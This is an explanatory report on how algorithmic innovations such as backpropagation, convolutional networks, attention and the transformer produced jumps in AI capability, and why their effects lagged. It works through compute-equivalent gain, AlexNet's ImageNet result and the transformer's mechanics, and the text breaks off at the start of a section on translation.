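# The algorithmic ideas behind sudden gains in AI capability, and why their effects came late

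## What counts as an algorithmic innovation, a jump and a lag

An algorithmic innovation in artificial intelligence (AI) is a new method for building, training or running a system, as opposed to a bigger budget for the old method. Researchers credit a few of these methods with abrupt gains in what AI systems can do: convolutional networks in image recognition, the transformer in language and, more recently, training models to reason in mathematics and programming. Most of the ideas had been published in some form years before the gains, and their economic effects came later still. An idea's "gain" (how much it contributed) and its "lag" (how late its effects came) are less precise terms than they sound.

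### How developers make a language model

Almost all leading AI systems are neural networks. A network is a stack of layers, each containing many simple units. A unit takes in numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the result after a simple adjustment. The weights, along with a few other adjustable numbers, are the network's parameters. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Training sets their values. The network makes a prediction, a program measures how wrong it was, and an algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how, after enough repetitions, the first layers of an image model may pick out edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

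A language model applies the same procedure to text. It reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its error, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. The loss is about 10.8 for a model that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens, and 0 for a model that is always certain and always right. No model can reach 0 on real text, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write.

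Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so training a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. The largest training runs of 2025 probably passed $10^{26}$ FLOP, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

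The first and usually longest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict an enormous collection of text. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but has been trained only to continue documents, not to answer questions. Everything after that is post-training. Some of it is further training in prediction, on examples chosen from one field. Some is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and the training algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn a reward. The reward can come from people's preferences between answers, or from a program that checks whether a calculation or a piece of code is correct; researchers call the second kind reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Running the finished model is called inference. Each run uses compute, and some methods get better answers by using more of it.

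*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) separates three inputs to progress: compute, data and algorithmic innovation. The boundary of algorithmic innovation is somewhat unclear. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts everything except compute under "training algorithm", including the choice of how to split a budget between a bigger model and more text. A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research institute, uses the term "software progress" instead, because much of what people call better algorithms may be better data. Training on human preferences, for instance, is a method that needs a kind of data nobody had collected before. A workable test is whether another team could use a written description of the idea to get better results with the same chips. By that test, a rule for filtering text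 counts as an algorithmic innovation, but buying more text does not.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Computer scientists judge a sorting method by how many steps it needs to sort a list of a given length. Hernandez and Brown applied the same approach to neural networks by fixing a level of performance and comparing how much compute each method needs to reach it. They chose the performance of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest in image recognition, and found that by 2019 other networks could match it with a 44th of the compute. The compute-equivalent gain expresses such a comparison as a ratio. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the example of an innovation that halves the compute needed for a given loss, which has a gain of 2.

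A single ratio can describe the gain accurately only if the innovation helps small and large models equally, and it may not. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the gain as a function of compute, $f(C)$. The new method needs compute $C/f(C)$ to match the performance of the old method with compute $C$.

In the simple case, $f(C) = 2$ everywhere. A team with a budget of $10^{18}$ FLOP can get the old result with $5 \times 10^{17}$, and a team with a million times as much compute also needs only half of it. On a graph of performance against the logarithm of compute, the whole curve shifts left by a fixed distance. People who think this way often speak of "effective compute", meaning actual compute times the gain.

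A scale-dependent innovation changes the slope of the curve as well. Take an invented pair of methods with these losses:

$$L_{\text{old}}(C) = \left(\frac{C}{10^{12}}\right)^{-0.05} \qquad L_{\text{new}}(C) = \left(\frac{C}{10^{12}}\right)^{-0.06}$$

The exponents look almost alike. To find the gain, set the new method's loss at $C/f$ equal to the old method's loss at $C$:

$$\left(\frac{C/f}{10^{12}}\right)^{-0.06} = \left(\frac{C}{10^{12}}\right)^{-0.05}$$

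Raising both sides to the power $-1/0.06$ leaves $C/(f \cdot 10^{12}) = (C/10^{12})^{5/6}$, and so

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{C}{10^{12}}\right)^{1/6}$$

| Old method's compute (FLOP) | Loss it reaches | Compute the new method needs for that loss | Gain $f(C)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{12}$ | 1.00 | $10^{12}$ | 1 |
| $10^{15}$ | 0.71 | $3.2 \times 10^{14}$ | 3.2 |
| $10^{18}$ | 0.50 | $10^{17}$ | 10 |
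| $10^{21}$ | 0.35 | $3.2 \times 10^{19}$ | 32 |
| $10^{24}$ | 0.25 | $10^{22}$ | 100 |

So the same idea gives one laboratory a 10-fold gain and another a 100-fold gain. At $10^{13}$ FLOP the gain would be only about 1.5-fold, which a little extra tuning of the old method might wipe out, and below $10^{12}$ the new method is worse. (Real loss curves also flatten towards a floor, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers subtract an estimate of that floor before they fit a curve. Gundlach and colleagues used 1.9 in their experiments; the example uses zero.) Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that if researchers somehow knew a gain was constant, they could measure it with one test at any size, whereas a scale-dependent gain requires tests at many sizes.

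If a gain varies with scale, its size also depends on which method's budget is held fixed. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, fix the new method's budget. They measure performance at compute $C$ with and without the improvement, estimate the compute $C'$ that the old method would need to match the new one, and report $C'/C$. With a constant gain, the choice makes no difference. In the invented example, the new method at $10^{18}$ FLOP reaches a loss that the old method reaches only at about $1.6 \times 10^{19}$, a gain of 16 where the table has 10. At $10^{24}$ the gain is about 250 where the table has 100. Neither convention is wrong, but a gain that varies with scale doesn't mean much unless it is quoted with a budget and which method used it.

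### Where the efficiency measure fits badly

Some of the most important innovations barely show up as savings in training compute. One example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on demonstrations and human preferences. A survey by Davidson and colleagues estimated its compute-equivalent gain at more than 3,900-fold on following instructions and more than 130-fold on some other language tests, but found no gain on many more. These results vary too much for an average to be informative. The first two figures are lower bounds because the survey relied on published results. When a small improved model beats a larger unimproved one, the gain is at least the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller's.

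The likely reason is that further pretraining teaches a model to predict text better, which is only loosely connected with doing what a user asks. The old method therefore improves very slowly on that test and would need an enormous amount of compute to catch up. If it levels off short of the target, the gain is undefined, or can be treated as infinite. The same problem arises with any innovation that gives a model an ability the old method never produces, and Hernandez and Brown thought that new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than the efficiency gains they could measure.

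Other innovations have benefits that a FLOP count doesn't measure. Flash Attention, a way of organising a transformer's calculations on a chip, saves time and energy without changing the number of operations. Certain methods of rescaling the numbers inside a network save little compute, as Gundlach and colleagues note, but they make a training run less likely to fail, which may matter more to a developer with months of chip time at stake. Some techniques reduce the training compute needed but make inference more expensive. One in the survey by Davidson and colleagues uses a second model to grade 100 candidate solutions and submit the best. On a mathematics test, this improved results as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold, but it made each answer about 200 times as expensive.

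There is not yet a usable $f(C)$ for training models to reason. Forethought finds no work that gives one for RLVR. It also points out that pretraining loss, which most measured gains are based on, is not something anyone wants for its own sake. Compute-equivalent gain is therefore a decent measure for architectures, optimisers and budgeting rules, but a poor one for much of post-training.

### Jumps

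A jump is a gain well above the previous trend on a stated measure. The research group AI Impacts defines it more exactly, by how many years early the progress arrived. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a quantity that stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new invention then raises it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. The group calls jumps of more than 10 years moderate and those of more than 100 years large.

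AlexNet fails this test. It mislabelled 16.4% of images in 2012, when no other team in the contest's three years had got below 25%, yet AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at 3 years of previous progress. The figure rises to 4 years if one uses the logarithm of the error rate, or 6 with its reciprocal. There is a case for such transformations, since going from 50% wrong to 49% is surely easier than halving an error rate of 2%, but it doesn't settle which one to use. Worse, the contest had run only twice before, which is too few results to establish a trend, since almost any curve can be fitted to two points.

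A ten-year threshold suits ships and bridges, which have centuries of records. AI tests seldom last ten years, so the threshold would rule out nearly everything in the field. The looser definition, with no minimum size, is better for AI, but it makes "jump" partly a matter of judgement, and a claim about a jump has to state the measure used and the trend it is compared with.

A jump in level also differs from a change of pace. According to AI Impacts, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43 after the invention of the printing press, and a change like that can matter more than any single jump. This distinction roughly matches the two kinds of gain. An innovation with a constant gain produces one jump. A scale-dependent innovation may produce almost no jump at first, but its gain can then grow for years as training compute increases. Gundlach and colleagues cite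 an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the gain in the invented example would rise by a little over a quarter every year without any new innovation. An observer who saw only the results could mistake this for a steady supply of new ideas.

### Lags and the choice of cases

An idea's research lag is the number of years from its first publication to the first result in which it clearly changed what the best systems could do. Its adoption lag is the time from that result to routine use in leading systems or products. Neither includes the additional time before effects on economic output or employment.

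Both lags depend heavily on which paper counts as the origin. Suppose someone describes a trick in 1990 and tries it on toy data, someone else gives it the form that engineers later use in 2005, and a system built on it beats all rivals in 2015. The research lag is either 25 years or 10, and both answers are defensible. If we count from the earliest ancestor, every idea looks neglected, because nearly every idea has one. Counting from the version that worked makes the lag look short, but it leaves out the years people spent finding out how to make the idea work. The choice can also change the adoption lag, which is measured from the breakthrough, because a historian who treats the 2005 paper as a new idea may also pick a different result as the breakthrough.

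The end of the adoption lag is also hard to date because developers keep much of what they do private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the shortage of public information about how they build the most advanced models among its main gaps in evidence. A leading laboratory may start using a method well before there is any public sign of it, so an adoption lag measured from public documents is often an upper limit.

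This report covers seven cases. Three are architectures, meaning ways of wiring a network: convolutional networks, the transformer, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Another is a rule for dividing compute between model size and data, and another is the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters during training. The last two, learning from human preferences and learning to reason, are part of post-training. All seven are well documented in published work, and people have often credited them with a jump or expected one from them.

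That last criterion limits what we can learn from the seven famous AI ideas. They can show how a jump comes about and how long it took, but not how often a promising paper leads to one, because the sample leaves out the papers that led nowhere. AI Impacts had a similar problem. It looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, found a jump of more than ten years in 20 of its 38 trends, and warned that this was at best an upper bound on how common such jumps are in technology generally.

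## Backpropagation and convolutional networks: from the 1980s to AlexNet in 2012

The convolutional network, the oldest of the seven cases, combines backpropagation, a way to work out how each parameter of a network should change, with convolution, a way to wire a network for images. Researchers had both by the end of the 1980s. In 2012 AlexNet, a convolutional network from the University of Toronto, beat every hand-designed system in the largest image-recognition contest of its day, and within two years nearly all competitors had switched to convolutional networks.

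### Backpropagation

To train a network, we need to know for every parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and by how much. The parameter's gradient is the number that gives both. Take a network with one input $x$, one hidden unit $h = w_1 x$ and one output $y = w_2 h$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the only weights. Let $x = 2$, $w_1 = 0.5$ and $w_2 = 3$, so that $h = 1$ and $y = 3$. If the right answer is 2 and the error is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-2)^2$, then $E = 0.5$.

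Backpropagation starts at the error and works back towards the input, multiplying slopes along the way. This is the chain rule of calculus:

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial y} = y - 2 = 1$$

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_2} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial y} \cdot h = 1 \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial h} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial y} \cdot w_2 = 3$$

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_1} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial h} \cdot x = 6$$

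Both weights should decrease, $w_1$ by six times as much as $w_2$. Subtracting a hundredth of each gradient gives $w_1 = 0.44$ and $w_2 = 2.99$. The output is now about 2.63 and the error about 0.20, less than half what it was.

One could also find the gradients by trial. If we raise $w_1$ to 0.501 and run the network again, the error goes up by about 0.006, which gives the same slope of 6. But this takes an extra run for every parameter, so adjusting AlexNet's roughly 60 million parameters once would take about 60 million runs. Backpropagation computes $\partial E/\partial h$ once and reuses it for everything below $h$, so one backward sweep gives all the gradients. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural-network researcher, notes in his survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) that the sweep takes about as much computation as running the network forwards.

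Several people can claim to have invented backpropagation. Schmidhuber gives priority to Seppo Linnainmaa, whose 1970 master's thesis described the general method without mentioning neural networks. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, finds that people in various fields had been suggesting the method since the late 1960s, if not earlier. Paul Werbos discussed its use in neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis and applied it to them in 1981. According to *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the most famous paper on backpropagation, said in a 2018 interview that many others had invented it before him.

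The perceptron, a network from 1958, had only one layer of adjustable weights, and in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved how limited it was, as Vardi recounts in *The Long Game of Research*. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made backpropagation popular by showing that, with this method, the units in the middle of a network came to represent useful features of the task that nobody had specified.

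### Convolution

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In a fully connected layer, every unit takes in every pixel and has a separate weight for each one, so a network that has learned to detect an edge in the top left corner has to learn to detect it again in the bottom right. In a convolutional layer, each unit takes in only a small patch of the image, and units covering different patches all use the same small set of weights, called a filter.

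Take a filter with two weights, $-1$ and $+1$, and slide it along this row of pixels:

$$10,\ 10,\ 10,\ 80,\ 80,\ 80$$

At each position, the filter multiplies the two pixels by its two weights and adds the products. The results are 0, 0, 70, 0, 0. The 70 marks the change from dark to bright, and it would appear wherever in the row that change occurred. Real filters cover a square patch, and training sets their weights by backpropagation, adding up the gradients from every position where the filter was used. Pooling layers between some of the convolutional layers summarise each filter's results over neighbouring positions, for instance by keeping only the largest.

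Convolutional layers need far fewer parameters than fully connected ones. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, which makes 34,848 weights. A fully connected layer with the same numbers of inputs and outputs (150,528 and 290,400) would need about 44 billion. This saving depends on assuming that nearby pixels are related and that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, who introduced AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), call such assumptions "mostly correct" for images.

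Kunihiko Fukushima proposed a convolutional network in 1980, inspired by studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. He did not train it with backpropagation. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a convolutional network on handwritten digits, and in 1998 they published a fuller version for reading documents. By then banks were using such networks to read cheques, a narrow task with small images and few possible answers.

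Interest faded anyway. In the 2018 interview, Hinton says this was because a rival method, the support vector machine, began to do better on handwritten digits, which had been a showcase for backpropagation. Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher who was then a sceptic, recalls in Communications of the ACM an inside joke that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title lowered its chances of acceptance at the field's own neural-network conference. Most of his colleagues hand-designed the features a vision system should look for, such as particular patterns of edges, and used machine learning only for the last step.

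### Why deep networks trained badly

The sceptics had a point, because networks with many layers really were hard to train. The two-weight example left out the adjustment that each unit makes before it passes on its result. That adjustment was often an S-shaped curve such as the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Backpropagation has to multiply by the slope of this curve at every layer. The slope is 0.25 at its steepest, and only about 0.02 where the input is 4. If the weights are around 1, then after eight layers the gradient has shrunk to at most

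$$0.25^8 \approx 0.000015$$

of its original size. The layers nearest the image then hardly change, although everything above depends on them. Researchers call this the vanishing gradient problem. Larger weights can offset the shrinkage, but then the product may explode instead.

A rectified linear unit replaces the S-shaped curve with $f(x) = \max(0, x)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope is 1 whenever the unit is active, so multiplying the slopes of active units through any number of layers still gives 1. Krizhevsky and colleagues compared the two kinds of unit on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. A four-layer convolutional network with rectified linear units reached 25% training error six times faster than one with the hyperbolic tangent, another S-shaped curve. They wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks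 without rectified linear units.

Dropout reduces overfitting, in which a network learns peculiarities of its training images that don't carry over to new ones. For each training example, the program switches off a random half of the units in the chosen layers, so each unit's output has to be useful in combination with many different sets of other units. After training, all the units stay on and the program halves their outputs to compensate. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps AlexNet needed, but without it the network overfitted substantially.

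Graphics processors (GPUs) made the extra steps practical. Manufacturers developed GPUs for video games, which require many simple calculations at once, as convolution does. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote their own convolution code for GPUs and released it publicly.

In 2011, the year before AlexNet, Dan Cireşan, Schmidhuber and colleagues in Switzerland won contests in recognising traffic signs and handwritten Chinese characters with convolutional networks trained on GPUs. Krizhevsky and colleagues credit the Swiss group with the best result on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits (an error below 0.3%), and compare AlexNet's layout to one of the group's designs. But the approach had not yet won on data that mainstream vision researchers took seriously. Malik writes that they regarded MNIST and CIFAR as "toy datasets", and he remembers telling Hinton that only results on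 real-world images would convince them.

### AlexNet's result

ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li's group released in 2009, supplied those images. It contains about 15 million pictures from the web in roughly 22,000 categories, labelled by workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The annual contest used 1,000 of the categories, with about 1.2 million training images. Each picture has one label even if it shows several things, so the organisers allowed five guesses. The top-5 error is the share of pictures for which none of the five guesses matches the label.

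AlexNet has about 60 million parameters in five convolutional and three fully connected layers. It was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one GTX 580, a consumer GPU, so Krizhevsky and colleagues split it across two. They enlarged the training set with shifted and mirrored copies of each picture and went through the set about 90 times in five to six days.

| Entry in the 2012 contest | Top-5 error |
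|---|---|
| One AlexNet | 18.2% |
| Average of five | 16.4% |
| Average of seven, two of them first trained on all of ImageNet | 15.3% |
| Runner-up, an average of several classifiers using hand-designed features | 26.2% |

The usual comparison of error rates, 15.3% against 26.2%, slightly overstates AlexNet's lead, because two of the seven networks averaged to get 15.3% had been trained on extra data. The average of the other five is a fairer match for the runner-up, which was also an average. A single AlexNet network would still have won by 8 percentage points.

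Those 8 points are hard to divide among the paper's innovations. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that adjusting each unit's output according to its neighbours' cut the top-5 error by 1.2 points, using two GPUs to train a network twice as wide cut it by another 1.2, and overlapping the pooling regions cut it by 0.3. Together these account for less than 3 points. The paper gives no contest error for a version without dropout or rectified linear units, presumably because a network of that size would have overfitted badly or taken too long to train. Most of the lead probably came from having a large, deep convolutional network that could be trained at all. Depth mattered, since removing any one of the middle layers lowered first-guess accuracy by about 2 points.

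### Was it a break in the trend?

The estimate by AI Impacts, that AlexNet was worth between 3 and 6 years of earlier progress, is easy to reconstruct. The winning errors in 2010 and 2011 were 28.2% and 25.8%, an improvement of 2.4 points a year. A straight line through them predicts 23.4% for 2012. AlexNet's 16.4% (the result without extra data) was 7 points better, and

$$\frac{23.4 - 16.4}{2.4} \approx 2.9 \text{ years}$$

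The higher figures come from the same calculation using the logarithm or the reciprocal of the error. The estimate is also fragile, because including one more contest entry changes it from 3 years to nearly 10. Without AlexNet, the best result of 2012 would have been the runner-up's 26.2% error, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. The older methods would then have improved by only 2 points in two years. At that rate, AlexNet's lead of 9.8 points over the runner-up equals nearly 10 years of progress, just short of AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate jump. AI Impacts has good reason to use only earlier results, since it wants to know how surprising AlexNet was when it appeared, but an estimate this sensitive to one entry is weak evidence of the size of the jump.

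The years after 2012 provide better evidence. In the table below, the errors up to 2014 come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014), and the last two come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
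| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The error fell by about 9% from 2010 to 2011, and by about 40% a year from 2012 to 2015. So AlexNet looks at least as much like the start of a faster trend as a one-off jump. But some of the acceleration must have come from extra effort. Russakovsky and colleagues counted 24 teams in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined.

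### Residual connections and cheaper training

The 2015 winner, ResNet, introduced the next important idea. Rectified linear units keep the S-shaped curve's small slopes out of the product that backpropagation computes, but the weights are still in it, and researchers who kept adding layers eventually got worse results. This happened even on the training images, so overfitting wasn't the cause. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft added a shortcut around each small group of layers. If the group computes $F(x)$ from its input $x$, the shortcut adds the input back:

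$$y = x + F(x) \qquad \frac{dy}{dx} = 1 + F'(x)$$

Suppose the slope $F'(x)$ is 0.1 in each of 20 groups of layers. Without shortcuts, the gradient shrinks to $0.1^{20} = 10^{-20}$ of its original size. With shortcuts, it is multiplied by $1.1^{20}$, or about 6.7. If the slopes are all $-0.1$, the factor with shortcuts is $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12. Both leave a usable gradient. Shortcuts also help when a group isn't needed. The group does no harm if it learns to output zero, because its input then passes through unchanged. Without a shortcut, it would have to learn to copy its input.

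Kaiming He and colleagues used residual connections to train networks of up to 152 layers. ResNet's error rate was 3.57%, lower than the 5.1% that AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* reports for the better human annotator. Some writers call this "super-human", but one person's score in a test with 1,000 categories is weak evidence for that claim.

Better methods and bigger networks both reduced contest errors, so the errors alone don't show how much each contributed. VGG-11, from a family of networks that did well in 2014, ended up more accurate than AlexNet but used more compute to reach every level of accuracy along the way. Hernandez and Brown therefore held accuracy fixed. They found that the compute needed to reach AlexNet-level accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law, the historical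 rate of improvement in chips, would have made computing about 11 times cheaper. The most efficient network they measured, EfficientNet-b0, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass.

Hernandez and Brown credit the gain to residual connections, batch normalisation (which rescales the numbers inside a network during training), sparser wiring, automated search for designs and better choices of size. This list is mostly informed opinion, because they ran few ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time). The total is also uncertain. Their AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and the gain would have been 30-fold if its designers had stopped there. On the other hand, the figure starts from AlexNet, so it leaves out whatever AlexNet saved compared with earlier hand-designed systems.

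### The lags

Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation had a research lag of 23 years, from LeCun's work in 1989 to AlexNet in 2012. For backpropagation alone, the lag was 26 years from the 1986 paper or 42 from Linnainmaa's thesis. The length depends just as much on which result is chosen as the endpoint, and for reading cheques it was under ten years. In a preface to a 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues attributed the long delay to a shortage of labelled data and computing power.

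The adoption lag was one to two years. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), no team entered a deep-learning model in the ImageNet contest in 2010 or 2011, and AlexNet was the only one in 2012. Russakovsky and colleagues found convolutional networks in the vast majority of entries in 2013. Companies also moved quickly, and by 2017 Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu had all deployed deep networks widely. Some individual researchers were slower, though. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao and Li, 2025) followed more than 5,000 who had published at leading machine-learning conferences in the decade before the shift to deep learning, and found that those with more past success adapted more slowly. Residual connections had practically no research lag, because He and colleagues published the idea and won the contest with it in the same year.

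## The transformer: from recurrent networks to GPT-3

Residual connections soon became part of the transformer, the architecture behind GPT-3 and nearly every large language model since. The transformer's other main ingredient is attention, a calculation that lets a network draw directly on any part of a text. Researchers first added attention to translation systems in 2014, and in 2017 a team at Google built a network that relied on it almost entirely. The network translated well, but the design had its larger effect only when developers trained much bigger versions, such as GPT-3 in 2020, which took more than 13,000 times as much training compute as the larger of the team's two 2017 models.

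### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

Texts vary in length, which is awkward for a network with a fixed number of inputs. A recurrent network gets around this by reading one token at a time and using the same weights at every step. It keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$, as a running summary of the text so far. At step $t$ it combines the new token $x_t$ with the previous summary:

$$h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

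During training, a recurrent network acts like a network with one layer per token, so the vanishing gradient problem returns. If each step multiplies the gradient by 0.9, only $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$ of it is left after 50 steps, and the network hardly learns to use anything it read 50 tokens earlier.

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a remedy in 1997, the long short-term memory (LSTM). It adds a memory cell $c$ that the network updates mostly by addition. In the version that later became standard,

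$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the new content. The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new content to add. The network computes both gates from the current token and the previous state. If $f_t$ stays at 0.99, the memory path preserves $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$ of the gradient over 50 tokens. ResNet's shortcuts do much the same thing across layers.

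The LSTM still had the other weakness of recurrent networks, which can't compute $h_t$ until they have $h_{t-1}$. A 1,000-token text takes 1,000 consecutive steps, no matter how many processors are available. Developers can train on many texts in parallel, but memory limits how many, especially when the texts are long.

Slow training mattered because language models needed so much data. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) found that the error of LSTM language models fell as a power of the amount of training text, with exponents between −0.06 and −0.09. At those rates, halving the error takes roughly 2,000 to 100,000 times as much text. LSTMs did improve with scale, but a design that could use many processors at once had a lot to gain.

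### Attention as an addition to recurrent networks

Neural translation systems in 2014 used two recurrent networks. An encoder compressed the source sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a decoder wrote the translation from that list. The list was the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this was why translations of long sentences were so poor.

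Their system keeps the encoder's state $h_j$ at every source word $j$. Before the decoder writes its $i$-th word, a small network gives each source position a score $e_{ij}$ for how relevant it is. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the decoder receives the weighted average of the states:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})} \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, h_j$$

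This weighted average is called attention. Every operation has a gradient, so backpropagation can train the scoring network along with the rest of the system, without labels showing which French word corresponds to which English word. In translating "European Economic Area", the system put most weight on "Area" while writing "zone", then on "Economic" and finally on "European", following French word order.

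The usual measure of translation quality is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises with the number of short word sequences that a translation shares with a human one. Bahdanau and colleagues compared systems that translated English to French. Their vocabulary had only 30,000 words per language, so they also reported scores for sentences without unknown words.

| System | BLEU, all sentences | BLEU, no unknown words |
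|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, no attention | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| Recurrent with attention | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| The same, trained for longer | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses, a conventional phrase-based system | 33.30 | 35.63 |

Attention added about 9 points when both versions trained for the same time. The version without it got much worse as sentences grew longer, while the version with it held up even at 50 words or more. Luong, Pham and Manning's *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) reported a 5-point gain from attention in translation between English and German. But the encoder and decoder were still recurrent, so training was as sequential as before.

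### The transformer, step by step

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrent networks and kept the attention. In the resulting model, the transformer, attention passes information between tokens in every layer. The version below is used in GPT-style language models, where each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens.

Each token starts as a list of numbers, 512 of them in the smaller 2017 model. A layer multiplies this list by three matrices of trained weights to produce three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, a token's query describes what kind of information would be useful at that position, its key describes what it has to offer, and its value is the information it passes on. (These descriptions are only an aid to intuition, since training determines what the numbers mean.) If $Q$, $K$ and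 $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and $d$ is the length of a key, then

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

For the three tokens "the dog barked", with keys of length 4, the query for "barked" might be $(2,0,2,0)$. The model scores a token by multiplying the query and that token's key number by number, adding up the products, and dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$.

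| Token | Key | Sum of products | Divided by 2 | Weight after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | $(0,1,0,1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | $(10,0)$ |
| dog | $(1,0,1,0)$ | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | $(0,10)$ |
| barked | $(1,0,0,0)$ | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | $(10,10)$ |

The weights are $e^0 = 1$, $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, each divided by their total of 11.11. The output for "barked" is the weighted average of the values, about $(3.3,\ 9.1)$. Most of the weight is on the value for "dog", so the network now has information about the subject at the verb's position.

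Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores in a range where training works. With keys of length 64 and random entries of typical size 1, the sums have a spread of about $\sqrt{64} = 8$. Two scores that differ by 8 give weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003, where the softmax is so flat that almost no gradient gets through. Dividing by 8 reduces the difference to 1 and gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

The model may need to relate "barked" to its subject for one purpose and to an adverb for another, so a single weighted average isn't enough. The transformer therefore runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own weight matrices. The smaller 2017 model has eight heads, each with keys of length 64, and joins their outputs. In a test at constant compute, a single head scored 0.9 BLEU below the best setting, but 32 heads also did slightly worse than eight.

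After attention, each token's list passes separately through a small two-layer network with rectified linear units. A residual shortcut runs around each of these two steps. The attention scores would not otherwise depend on a token's position in the text, so the model also adds to each token's list a pattern of numbers that marks its position.

In the example, the output for "barked" used the keys and values of "the" and "dog", but not their finished outputs. The rows of the calculation therefore don't depend on each other, and a GPU can compute all of them in a few large matrix multiplications. The training text also contains the right next token for every position, so one pass over a 1,000-token passage gives about 1,000 predictions to correct. To keep the network from copying the answers, the program sets the scores for later tokens to $-\infty$, which the softmax turns into a weight of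 0. The number of consecutive steps now depends on the number of layers instead of the length of the text. Generating new text is still sequential, because each token must be produced before the next can be computed.

Information also travels between distant words in fewer steps. Two words 40 tokens apart are 40 steps apart in a recurrent network but one step apart in a transformer. But the number of scores grows with the square of the text's length. For a text of $n$ tokens and lists of length $m$, an attention layer needs on the order of $n^2 m$ operations, while a recurrent layer needs on the order of $n m^2$. With $m = 512$, attention needs about a tenth as many operations as recurrence for 50 tokens, but about 200 times as many for 100,000 tokens.

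### A good translation system

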